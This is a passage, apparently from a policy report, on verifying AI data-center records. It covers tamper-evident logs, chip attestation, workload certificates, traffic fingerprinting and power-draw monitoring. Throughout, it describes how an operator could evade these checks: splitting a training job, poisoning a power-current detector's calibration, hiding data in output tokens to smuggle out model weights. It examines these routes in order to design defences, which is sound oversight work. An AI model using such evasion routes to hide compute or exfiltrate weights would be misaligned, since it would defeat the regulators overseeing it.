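Ayer traces most of the failures to two design choices. The original logs returned a signed promise immediately and had up to 24 hours to add the entry, so an overloaded log could miss the deadline or lose the entry. They also stored everything in large databases, which were hard to recover after a fault.

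In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suggested a new design in which the log's software adds an entry to the tree before it gives a receipt, and stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes or entries each. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, spent close to a million dollars a year on its old logs, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) cites Valsorda's estimate that a log of the new kind on one server would cost about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt now runs only logs of the new design.

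The new logs can still go offline. By March 2026 Chrome had rejected Cloudflare's logs because of intermittent outages, as a Cloudflare engineer explained in a reply to *Static CT Logs* (Suvorov, 2026). An operator of a licensed facility would probably do best to use software that others have run for years and to keep copies of the files at a second site.

### The log at the example facility

The records would stay in the operator's storage, and the log would hold their hashes. The log would have a separate entry for each change to a customer file, movement of an accelerator, firmware installation, door entry and administrator's command, and for the start, end and daily total of every job.

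Accelerator readings are too numerous to enter one by one, because the site produces 100,000 a second. The operator could instead hash them by rack. With 72 accelerators in each, the site has about 1,389 racks, and one entry per rack per minute comes to

1,389 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 730 million entries a year,

or 23 a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 a second on a single processor core. Each entry would contain the two hashes proposed earlier, one of the minute's detailed readings and one of the one-minute summary.

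The regulator could also download the hashes of all the entries, about 23 gigabytes a year. If a fire destroyed the operator's log system, the regulator could then produce its own proofs without reading any records. The license should set a minimum download speed. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan reported that his monitor was about 100 million entries behind and was receiving 70 a second when it needed about 120 to keep up.

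The hourly hashes suggested earlier would leave some records open to change for longer than necessary. The operator could instead make a checkpoint every minute and send it to the five witnesses, including the regulator. Chrome's rules offer a precedent, since they require logs of the new design to add every entry within a minute. The two schedules compare as follows:

| Record | When the entry closes | Longest time open to change, hourly checkpoints | Longest time open to change, one-minute checkpoints |
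|---|---|---|---|
| Door entry or administrator's command | Within seconds | About 1 hour | About 1 minute |
| Accelerator readings | Every minute | 1 hour 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| A job's daily total | Midnight | 25 hours | 24 hours 1 minute |

Frequent checkpoints do little to protect a job's daily total directly, but they protect the rack readings that the total can be checked against. If an employee cut the total from 60,000 accelerators to 30,000 at 11 p.m., the new figure would contradict 23 hours of readings already covered by the witnesses' checkpoints.

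An operator might also hold back a finished entry and add it later with a false time. To expose this, the software that writes an entry should include the latest countersigned checkpoint in it. Nobody could have written the entry before that checkpoint existed, or after the first checkpoint that covers the entry. These two checkpoints are normally a minute apart, so the operator would need to explain a gap of six hours.

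A time stamp in the log shows when an entry was made, which may not be when the event happened. Haber and Stornetta noted that a stamp establishes the time of an event only if making the stamp is part of the event, and gave the example of a telephone switch that links each call to the one before. A job scheduler could do the same by writing the log entry as it starts the job, but if a clerk enters a delivery the next morning, the stamp will show only when the clerk entered it.

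The witnesses or the log system will sometimes be unavailable. Certificate authorities have to stop issuing certificates if they can't get enough log signatures, which Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* calls a "terrifying" bottleneck. Stopping the example facility would cost about $200,000 an hour in rent at $2 per accelerator-hour. It would be better to let jobs continue, queue the log entries, and require the operator to report the outage and add them once service returns.

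Someone at the regulator also has to respond to alarms. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that continually tests whether each log is available, complete and consistent. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours. A regulator overseeing a few dozen facilities could probably manage with a similar rota.

### Finding what never reached the log

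An append-only log proves that nobody has changed or reordered its entries, but not that they were true or complete.

Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to keep its logs complete. agwa.name's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) explains that browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. An authority that secretly issued a certificate would therefore gain little from leaving it out of the logs. Data centers have no similar check, because an accelerator runs an unrecorded job just as well as a recorded one.

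Sequence numbers and regular signals, which the license would already require for access logs, can fill part of that gap if every source of entries uses them. The door system, the job scheduler and each rack would number their own entries. Sources that may have no events for hours, such as a loading-dock door, should send a *heartbeat*, an entry every minute recording that nothing has happened.

The rack readings already work as heartbeats because the monitor expects 1,389 of them every minute. An operator who hid 60,000 accelerators for three days by switching off their readings would leave about 3.6 million expected entries missing (about 833 racks for 4,320 minutes). A checkpoint that is late or repeats an old time should also count as a missing heartbeat. Valsorda argues in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026) that a certificate log with an out-of-date checkpoint breaks the rules as much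 as one that is offline.

These measures detect when a source stops logging, or when entries disappear after the source has numbered them. They do not detect a rack that the operator never connected to the log, or a scheduler altered to skip certain jobs before it assigns a number.

### Deleting a record from a log that nobody can edit

The retention schedule requires the operator to delete access logs after 30 months, and privacy law may require it to delete a person's data sooner. If the append-only log contained the records themselves, the operator would have to break the log to delete them.

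The operator can mostly solve this by keeping only salted hashes in the log, as suggested earlier for inference requests. Door records need salts too, because without them a computer could quickly try every combination of employee, door and time. The operator stores each record's salt with the record and destroys both when the retention period ends. The hash stays in the tree, so the proofs for every other entry still work, but nobody can use it to learn who opened the door.

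Destroying a key has a similar effect for records that exist in many copies. The operator encrypts each record before copying it to write-once storage and backups, and keeps the keys elsewhere. Destroying a record's key then makes every copy unreadable, including those on disks that nobody can erase.

Each record should have its own key. If one key covered a month of door entries, a court order to preserve one employee's entries would require the operator to keep everyone's. Separate 32-byte keys for a million records take up only 32 megabytes.

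After destroying a key, the operator can't prove that nobody copied it first, and the encrypted record remains, so a future weakness in the encryption could expose it. For the most sensitive records, deleting the file and its salt is safer wherever the operator can reach every copy. The log still shows that an entry existed at a certain time, and European privacy regulators might object to that in some cases.

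A dishonest operator could also delete an awkward record and claim that it had expired. Every log entry should therefore state the record's type and the earliest date on which the operator may delete it. Crosby and Wallach developed a way to check many entries at once for early deletion. Each hash in the tree also covers a summary of the entries below it, which here could be the latest of their deletion dates. In the eight-entry tree, if the latest date among entries 5 to 8 were January 2030, N would carry that date. From February 2030, the operator could discard everything below N, keep N itself, and prove that it had removed nothing early. A court order that postpones deletion would need its own entry, because nobody can change the dates already in the tree.

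### When a blockchain would help

A blockchain is also a chain of hashes, and Bitcoin's founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta's work. A blockchain adds a way for many computers to agree on the next entry when no one is in charge and anyone may join. A currency needs this because two people might claim the same coin. The licensed facility's log has one known author, the operator, so outsiders only have to check that they all see the same log. Five witnesses can do that in seconds without a blockchain's fees and delays.

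Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without fixed witnesses. The hash of a document selects *k* people from a public directory, and all of them must sign. If a fraction *ε* of the directory is corrupt, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ versions of the document before the hash selects only accomplices. With 20 percent corrupt and ten signers, that is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million versions, which a computer could try in seconds. With 30 signers, the forger would have to try about 10²¹ versions. This works for a large public, but a regulator would struggle to find hundreds of independent organizations willing to sign at any moment.

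A blockchain becomes useful when people can't agree on witnesses, or fear that all of them could come under the same pressure. This might apply to two governments checking each other's data centers, or to a public that suspects its own regulator of helping an operator rewrite the log. The operator could then post one checkpoint a day on a public blockchain. Each checkpoint takes up a few hundred bytes and reveals no records. The operator would have to post every checkpoint under one published key, so that anyone could find two that conflicted. A daily notice in several newspapers would serve nearly the same purpose, as Surety has shown.

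## Checking records at the point where they are made

An append-only log can't expose an entry that was false when it was made, such as the 90-day job entered as two unrelated jobs on 30,000 accelerators each. Evidence not written by the operator's staff could come from the accelerators, from a second chip sealed in beside each one, or from devices on the cables that leave the building. Accelerators already on sale can provide attestations, but these cover much less than a workload record.

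### From factory key to signed report

NVIDIA has published little about how its accelerators produce attestations. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs the process on the H100 from patents, driver code and intercepted messages:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip. Each chip has a different key, which nobody can change and which only one small processor inside the chip can read.
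2. When the chip starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it, and hashes what it loads. It then derives a second key, for signing reports, from the factory secret and the firmware hashes. Different firmware therefore produces a different signing key.
3. The verifier, a program run by whoever wants to check the chip, sends a new random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
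4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the chip's signing key up to NVIDIA, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware. A single mismatch fails the check.

NVIDIA makes the chip, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and, according to the company, runs a remote verification service. A regulator could run its own verifier but would still need NVIDIA's reference values. It would also have to rely on NVIDIA's account of what the firmware does, because much of the design is proprietary.

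That is tolerable for a US license, because a US regulator could demand documents from NVIDIA and the company would risk a great deal by helping a customer cheat. It is a much bigger obstacle for a treaty between rival governments, the case most of the research addresses.

### What the report leaves out

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns, including the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure startup is on, whether debugging is off, and whether the hashes match. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds that a verifier can confirm the chip is running in confidential-computing mode, which protects a job from the machine's operator. NVIDIA's list has no separate field for this mode, so the verifier presumably infers it from the hashes of the chip's settings.

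The report has no field for which job ran, what code or model weights it used, or what it was for. It also doesn't show where the chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, so the location checks described earlier would have to be done separately.

Attestation is still useful for the accelerator inventory. Suppose the regulator queries 100 randomly chosen accelerators every hour. If the operator had removed 751 accelerators, or loaded unapproved firmware on that many, about 18 checks a day would fail. The operator could store the attestation reports in its append-only log. But for the 90-day job, the reports would confirm only that 60,000 genuine chips were present, which the operator already admits in both of its false entries.

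The server's main processor can add evidence about the software loaded on it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains how an AMD processor signs a hash of what is loaded into a virtual machine (the kind of software-defined computer that cloud customers rent) at launch. Intel considers attesting both processor and accelerator more secure than attesting the accelerator alone. However, the launch hash doesn't cover software loaded later. If a customer starts a standard operating system and downloads its training code an hour later, the hash will be the same for every job.

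A regulator could partly fix this by approving a launch image that contains a logging program. The virtual machine can supply data for the processor's signed report, so the logging program could include the hash of each workload record. The signature would then show that approved software was present when the record was made, but not that the software had interpreted the job correctly.

### Confidential computing and its price

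Confidential computing encrypts a job's data in memory and on the links between chips, so the operator can run the job but cannot read or change it. Attestation lets the customer check that this protection is on before sending any data.

Confidential computing now works for jobs that use more than one accelerator, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* includes multi-accelerator examples for Hopper and Blackwell, the two latest chip generations it covers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with confidential computing on and off on eight accelerators in one server. Inference slowed by 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent in some poor configurations. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent, entirely because the accelerators had to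 encrypt the data they exchanged.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. They also didn't measure traffic between servers, and the example job would need about 7,500 servers of that size. At $2 an accelerator-hour, the job costs about $259 million, so a 10 to 13 percent slowdown would add $26 million to $34 million even if the links between servers added no cost. A license shouldn't require confidential computing for large training jobs just to improve the records.

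Confidential computing can also make record keeping harder, because an operator can't describe a job it can't see into. Confidential mode also deliberately disables some of the tools that measure what an accelerator is doing, so a regulator that planned to classify workloads from chip telemetry would have to find out which readings are still available. Where a tenant uses confidential computing, the rules should require that either the tenant or approved software inside the protected machine record the job.

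### Shavit's training transcripts

The idea that chips could record evidence about training for a regulator goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, mentioned earlier for its result on random inspections. Researchers had already proposed in 2021 that a developer save snapshots of a model's weights during training, so someone else could rerun a segment and check whether it led from one snapshot to the next. Shavit wanted the chip's firmware to take the snapshots, so the developer couldn't choose what to save.

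As Ansari describes the proposal, the firmware would hash each snapshot and either store the hash or send it to a server the regulator trusts. The developer would keep a *training transcript*, a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would collect hashes from a sample of chips and check whether the transcript accounts for them. A hash that doesn't belong to any declared training run would be evidence of an undeclared run.

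This could expose the split job. If the two groups of 30,000 accelerators held copies of one model, snapshots taken at the same step would have the same hash, which is very unlikely for two unrelated jobs.

Checking a transcript means revealing valuable code and data to somebody. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but Shavit thought they would require too much computing. He suggested that inspectors check transcripts on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and he left the design of a secure and efficient checking method to later research.

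Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked on that problem later in 2023. A dishonest developer might invent a transcript that leads to the right weights but doesn't match the real training run, for example by choosing starting weights or an order of data that produces those weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe the defenses that Choi's team proposed. The starting weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random, and each snapshot should show signs of having memorized the data the model had just seen.

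Baker and colleagues call the randomness defense powerful but note that experiments so far have been limited. The defense also doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning. This gap is serious because the method would miss part of the computing that the workload record is supposed to count.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an output. A customer loading a job would declare whether it was training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data would be. System software on the machines would then compare the declaration with what the job actually did, and secure startup would prevent the operator from replacing that software.

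That comparison is the hard part because the software can't assume that whatever enters the cluster is training data and whatever leaves is the model. A customer could disguise weights as ordinary output or generate data inside the cluster. The software might do the checks itself, or sign a log that the regulator could test later in a protected environment.

Each certificate could also list the chips that took part. The example job's certificate would then list all 60,000 accelerators, whatever the operator wrote in its own records. This would work only if the chips blocked data exchange with any chip that wasn't running the same system software.

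An operator might simply withhold a certificate, so Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose a missing one:

- Each chip keeps a counter that nobody can turn back. If it reads 412 and the operator hands over 409 certificates, three are missing.
- Each certificate states how many accelerator-hours the job used, so the regulator can compare the total with the site's capacity.
- Each chip limits its own performance unless it receives confirmation that the regulator has its certificates.

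The counter is the best of these for a record-keeping license. Limiting performance would let a regulator, or anyone who broke into its systems, slow down a whole data center, which is far more power than checking records requires.

Developers have released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software, but the full scheme is much further from ready. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to recognize disguised weights and data, and they doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are strong enough.

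### A second chip in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate chip, called a *guarantee processor*, do the checking. It would sit between the accelerator and everything else, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure, and could examine all the data and instructions going in and out. It would sign statements about the work. Guarantee processors on many accelerators could combine their statements into one, such as that a model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, without giving the exact figure.

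If someone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger the device to erase its secret keys. The design would be open source, so an operator could check that the device wasn't a spying tool and a regulator could check that it counted correctly. This is an advantage over today's attestation, where both have to trust proprietary firmware.

The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking unlicensed training runs above a set size. Petrie and colleagues treat this as optional, and a record duty doesn't need it. A version that only signs receipts would probably meet much less resistance from operators, who would otherwise worry that an outside party could switch off their chips.

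Nobody has a production-ready device. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering inside accelerators, plus another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By that estimate, a program that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Nobody has published how much an accelerator would slow down if a guarantee processor handled all its traffic.

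### When the operator owns the building

Published physical attacks have weakened trust in some attestation schemes. These attacks matter more for facility licensing than for ordinary cloud use, where customers mainly want protection from other customers and curious staff. Under a license, the operator itself may be the suspect, and it can spend months tampering with a chip without anyone outside knowing.

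How much a regulator can rely on attestation therefore depends on who has a reason to cheat. A tenant that rents accelerators remotely can't open the servers, so attestation is fairly good evidence against a tenant's false claims. It is weaker against an AI developer that trains its own models in its own building, where a regulator would need seals or cameras on the servers and evidence from outside the chips, such as measurements of the electric current they draw.

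Flaws can also be expensive to repair, because a manufacturer often can't fix hardware after making it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the chips in the example facility would cost $3 billion. Regulators are unlikely to order a replacement, so the license should specify what happens when researchers find a serious flaw. It could reasonably require more frequent physical inspections instead, until the operator next replaces its chips.

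### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center, without relying on the accelerators. An operator might still run a secret training job, but it would struggle to get the finished model out without leaving a fingerprint it couldn't explain.

A gateway device would sit on every link between the data center and the outside world. It would hash the contents of passing data in groups of packets and send the regulator only the hashes, which both sides would time-stamp. Later, the regulator could pick any hash and demand the original data. The operator would send that data to a secure facility, where software would hash it again and rerun the work that supposedly produced it. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, a random sample of 3,200 would have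 a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

An operator could still try to hide messages outside the hashed contents. Network packets have header fields that a sender can fill with almost any number, and the gap between two packets could also stand for a 0 or a 1. The gateway would overwrite those fields with random numbers and send packets on a fixed schedule.

If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither can steer the result. For example, if the operator commits to 0110 and the regulator to 1010, the device compares them bit by bit and puts a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1100.

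The device also does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The operator can verify that only hashes go to the regulator, and the regulator can verify that the device used the agreed random numbers.

### What the traffic design has yet to show

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a site with 100,000 accelerators, all serving a chatbot at full speed, would send out 40 gigabytes (320,000 megabits) a second, about 8,200 times as much. Other teams have built devices that clean traffic at 100,000 megabits a second, and a site could use several, which makes the gap less worrying. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device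 in a few months.

Storage is a bigger problem than they suggest. In their worst case, the site would send each token in its own 200-byte package, and the operator would have to keep

2 × 10⁸ × 200 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

a year, or 1.26 million terabytes. They put the cost at about €22.5 million, but that buys only the disks. At the $25 per terabyte a month assumed earlier, storage would cost about $378 million a year, more than a fifth of what the site's accelerators could earn. Compression and less wasteful packaging could reduce that by a factor of a hundred or more, so the cost is probably manageable.

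The privacy problem is harder to fix. The operator could answer a demand only if it still had the text of every reply to every user. A duty to keep it all would conflict with the limits suggested earlier on keeping content, and would almost certainly fail in the EU. A regulator could make its demands within 30 days, before the text expires, but that would not solve the problem for customers with zero-retention contracts. The design seems better suited to sites that mainly train models, where far less customer data would leave the building.

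The largest remaining leak is the model's own output. Tiny differences in arithmetic mean that rerunning a request doesn't always give exactly the same answer, so the regulator has to tolerate small discrepancies. An operator could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For the example facility, at 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, that comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 20 million bits a second,

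enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than five days. This assumes that every accelerator is serving users and that the operator controls all the answers, but even a tenth of that rate would get the model out within seven weeks. Some developers have made inference exactly repeatable, which would close most of this leak if others followed.

The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the cables. A technician who carried out a disk would defeat it, and so would a hidden radio, so it depends on door records, searches and cameras. It also would not stop an operator from secretly training a model and using it inside the building.

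It would also provide little direct evidence about the split job, because traffic at the edge of the site doesn't show how many accelerators worked on a model. Taps on the cables between servers could show that the two groups were exchanging data, but Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a server's connections could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. If the customer used confidential computing, the samples might be unreadable unless the customer disclosed its keys under controlled conditions.

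### What a regulator could use today

A license written now could require attestation of each accelerator when it first starts and at random times afterwards. Every method that would directly reveal the split job still needs development, so for several years regulators will have to find false entries mainly by comparing records from different sources.

| Method | What it can prove | Whom the regulator must trust | Can a regulator use it now? |
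|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator attestation | A genuine chip with known firmware answered at a certain time | The chip maker, and whoever guards the building | Yes |
| Processor and accelerator attestation with confidential computing | The machine started with approved software, and the job's data was protected from the operator | Both chip makers, and whoever approved the software | Yes within one server; cost across thousands of servers unknown |
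| Training transcripts | The declared code and data produced the model | The makers of the chip and its firmware, and whoever runs the neutral cluster | No, only limited experiments |
| Workload certificates | Which chips, code and data took part in a job, and whether any certificates are missing | The chip makers, and the developers of the system software | Only in a limited form |
| Guarantee processors | Totals and other facts about a job, without its details | The makers of the processor and its enclosure | No, probably not before the 2030s |
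| Traffic fingerprinting | Which data entered and left the site | No single processor, but the guards and cameras around the building | No, only a software simulation |

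## Inspecting the records and finding what is missing

An inspector who compares records should do so in a fixed order, because an operator that knows which entries the inspector will check can correct them first. A yearly inspection of the example facility could go like this:

1. **Fix the scope.** The inspector writes down the period, halls and computing threshold that the inspection covers. Before the operator knows the date, the inspector also asks the electric utility, the chip sellers and the largest customers for their records.
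2. **Get the latest checkpoint from a witness.** The inspector gets it from someone other than the operator and confirms that at least four of the five witnesses signed it.
3. **Verify the log.** The inspector checks that the log matches the checkpoint and extends the log from the previous inspection.
4. **Sample entries.** Only now does the inspector draw entries at random and ask for the records behind them.
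5. **Reconcile.** The inspector adds up the hours and compares the totals with the outside records.
6. **Interview staff** about whatever doesn't fit.
7. **Record the findings**, including the questions that remain open.

Verifying the log is quick. A computer that computes a million hashes a second can rebuild the root from a year's 730 million entry hashes in about 12 minutes. Software can also list any missing sequence numbers and heartbeats.

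An inspector can sample accelerator-hours at random instead of job entries, for example by asking what accelerator 41,207 was running at 3 a.m. on 9 April. Larger jobs are then more likely to be selected, whereas sampling job entries at random gives a huge false job the same chance of selection as a tiny honest one. Financial auditors sample dollars instead of invoices for the same reason.

At the example facility, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million accelerator-hours, or 7.9 percent of the year's total. An inspector who asks about 37 accelerator-hours chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of hitting the run at least once. The operator may still give a convincing false answer, so the inspector has to check each answer against the rack's readings and the customer's own records.

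### Making the hours add up

Compute accounting applies the bookkeeping of the accelerator inventory to time. Declared jobs, idle time and maintenance must add up to all the hours that the inventoried accelerators could supply. The operator then has to show, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, that too few unverified hours remain for a violation. A year's account might look like this:

| Use | Million accelerator-hours | How to check it |
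|---|---|---|
| The 90-day training job | 129.6 | Customer's records, rack readings |
| Other training jobs | 190.4 | The same |
| Inference | 420.0 | Request counts, rack readings |
| Idle time | 88.0 | Low power draw |
| Repair and maintenance | 42.0 | Work orders, door records |
| Unexplained | 6.0 | |
| **Capacity** | **876.0** | Accelerator inventory |

The unexplained hours are 0.7 percent of capacity, enough for about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below 10²⁶, but the 88 million idle hours would be enough for an entire run. The inspector therefore has to check idle time as carefully as the declared jobs.

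An operator could also hide work inside a declared job by overstating the hours the job needed. Suppose the 90-day job ran at 50 percent of peak but was recorded at 40 percent. It would have finished its 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 103.7 million accelerator-hours. The operator could have used the other 25.9 million accelerator-hours for 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations of undeclared work.

One solution from Baker and colleagues is to estimate how many hours each job would need if it ran efficiently, and to credit the operator with no more than that. But an honest operator with inefficient software then can't account for some of the hours it used. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help. An inspector could also rerun part of the job to see how efficient it was.

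### How much can stay unexplained

The tolerance has to shrink if the regulator wants to rule out smaller runs, or runs spread over several sites. This table shows the unexplained time at each site that would be enough to hide a run, assuming that every site resembles the example facility and does an equal share:

| Size of run | One site | Three sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 7.9% | 2.6% | 0.79% |
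| 10²⁵ operations | 0.79% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.008% |

These figures assume 40 percent utilization. At 60 percent, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need only 5.3 percent of one site's year.

A tolerance of 1 percent for unexplained hours seems reasonable for a single site and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a developer could hide a run of that size across eight sites that each left 1 percent unexplained, so the regulator also has to add up the unexplained hours across sites. It should carry them forward from year to year, since the developer could spread a run over several inspections.

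To keep the margin of error to 0.1 percent, the operator would have to account for each accelerator's time to within nine hours a year, and one slow repair could take that long. Compute accounting can therefore detect a large run at one site, but it probably can't rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations spread over ten sites.

### Records from outside the operator

The inspector can compare the account with at least five outside sources:

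| Source | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | Energy used with busy and idle hours | The operator may have its own generators |
| Network traffic | Data entering and leaving with declared datasets, models and users | Most training traffic stays inside the building |
| Invoices and bank payments | Hours paid for with hours recorded | An operator doesn't bill itself |
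| Purchase records | Chips and spare parts bought with the inventory | Another company may have bought them |
| Customers' own books | The customer's training logs and accounts with the operator's entry | The customer may be helping to cheat |

The customer's books offer the best chance of exposing the false entries that split the 90-day job in two. The customer would have paid for all 60,000 accelerators, and its engineers would have logged a single run on them. Both companies would have to falsify their records to hide this.

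Network traffic is much less useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the traffic entering and leaving a training site is modest and intermittent, and that an operator can disguise it or cut the training network off from the outside.

An operator that trains its own models has no outside customer, so electricity records matter more. If an accelerator draws one kilowatt when busy and 0.3 when idle, as assumed earlier, recording a run of 10²⁶ operations as idle time would leave about 49 gigawatt-hours unexplained, or 6 percent of the site's total for the year. The utility bill would reveal this gap if the operator had not taken care to hide it.

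An operator could offset the energy used by hidden work by saving energy on declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy an Nvidia A100 uses per operation. For 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator could therefore run declared work on numbers that take little energy, claim to have used more demanding ones, and use the difference for hidden work. In tests with matched total energy, the hidden work reached 41 percent of the chip's peak capacity.

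Kimpson and colleagues' worst-case limit on hidden work was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work on 8-bit numbers can run twice as fast as declared work on 16-bit numbers. The limit fell to 5.9 percent under much more favorable assumptions, including that the inspector could re-run the declared work at a known clock speed and knew what type of work the operator might be hiding. For the example facility, 5.9 percent of a year's peak capacity is about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, which is enough for a large run. This figure is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips and don't offer a formula for a whole site.

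The rhythm of a site's power draw may reveal more than the total. In large training runs, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested software that looks for this rhythm in simulated meter readings. From five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a day the software detected at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, that disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93 to 267 percent.

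Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center, and in the simulation one training run accounted for 90 percent of the site's peak AI load. The example facility trains some models openly, so its inspector would need separate meters for the halls the operator declared for inference.

### Checking declared work from the supply current

A regulator could instead record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything different, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the first known test of this approach using a sensor outside the chip. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200.

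The detection software learned only from recordings of idle time and two stages of inference, reading prompts and generating answers. Even without examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference requests, typically within three seconds.

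The false-alarm result is less certain. The software raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of that time and was otherwise idle. The software raised no alarms during inference, but such a short test can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, the example facility's 100,000 accelerators would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors could investigate only alarms that persisted across many connected accelerators.

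An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. The software was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

The recordings of permitted work are the easiest part to attack. If they leave out idle time, the alarm stays on whenever the chip is idle, and somebody will notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may learn to treat training as permitted. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level. Those 90 seconds reduced detection of one disguised run from 100 percent to zero, without causing more false alarms.

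Inspectors would therefore need to watch the recordings being made and later test the software with training they arranged themselves. Ordinary training isn't a hard enough test, because the corrupted software still detected more than 99 percent of it while missing the disguised run.

The experiment was far smaller than a full data center, using one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than a trillion-weight model. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector. A site with hundreds of customers would also need recordings of every kind of work they declared. The method looks more practical for a hall that serves a few known models than for one where tenants change their software every week.

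### Running part of a job again

An inspector can test a declared training job by re-running parts of it from saved snapshots of the model, as in the training transcripts described earlier. The inspector picks pairs of neighboring snapshots at random and repeats the declared work between them on hardware that both sides trust.

Re-running would also test whether the two declared jobs were really one. If all 60,000 accelerators were training one model, each update combined contributions from both halves. Re-running either declared job with only its own data would leave out the other half's contribution and wouldn't produce the recorded snapshot.

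Suppose the operator saved a snapshot every hour, which would divide the 90-day job into 2,160 segments. If 5 percent of the segments were false, re-running 59 would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment. Each segment takes 60,000 accelerator-hours, so the test would use about 3.5 million accelerator-hours and cost $7 million, or 2.7 percent of the cost of the job. A trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators would take almost five months to run it. Shorter segments would make the test cheaper, but the operator would have to store more snapshots. Regulators would probably re-run segments only for jobs that already looked suspicious.

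An honest operator can repeat a computation and get a different result, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of accelerators may finish their parts in a different order each time, so these differences accumulate.

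For inference, Baker and colleagues find fairly simple ways to remove the variation. The operator can record the starting values of its random-number generators, keep requests in their original groups, and use whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't matter. Training is harder to repeat exactly. The inspector could run the same segment several times on the trusted hardware, measure how much the honest results vary, and investigate only larger differences. If the honest results vary too much, a cheating operator's results can fall within the same range and go undetected.

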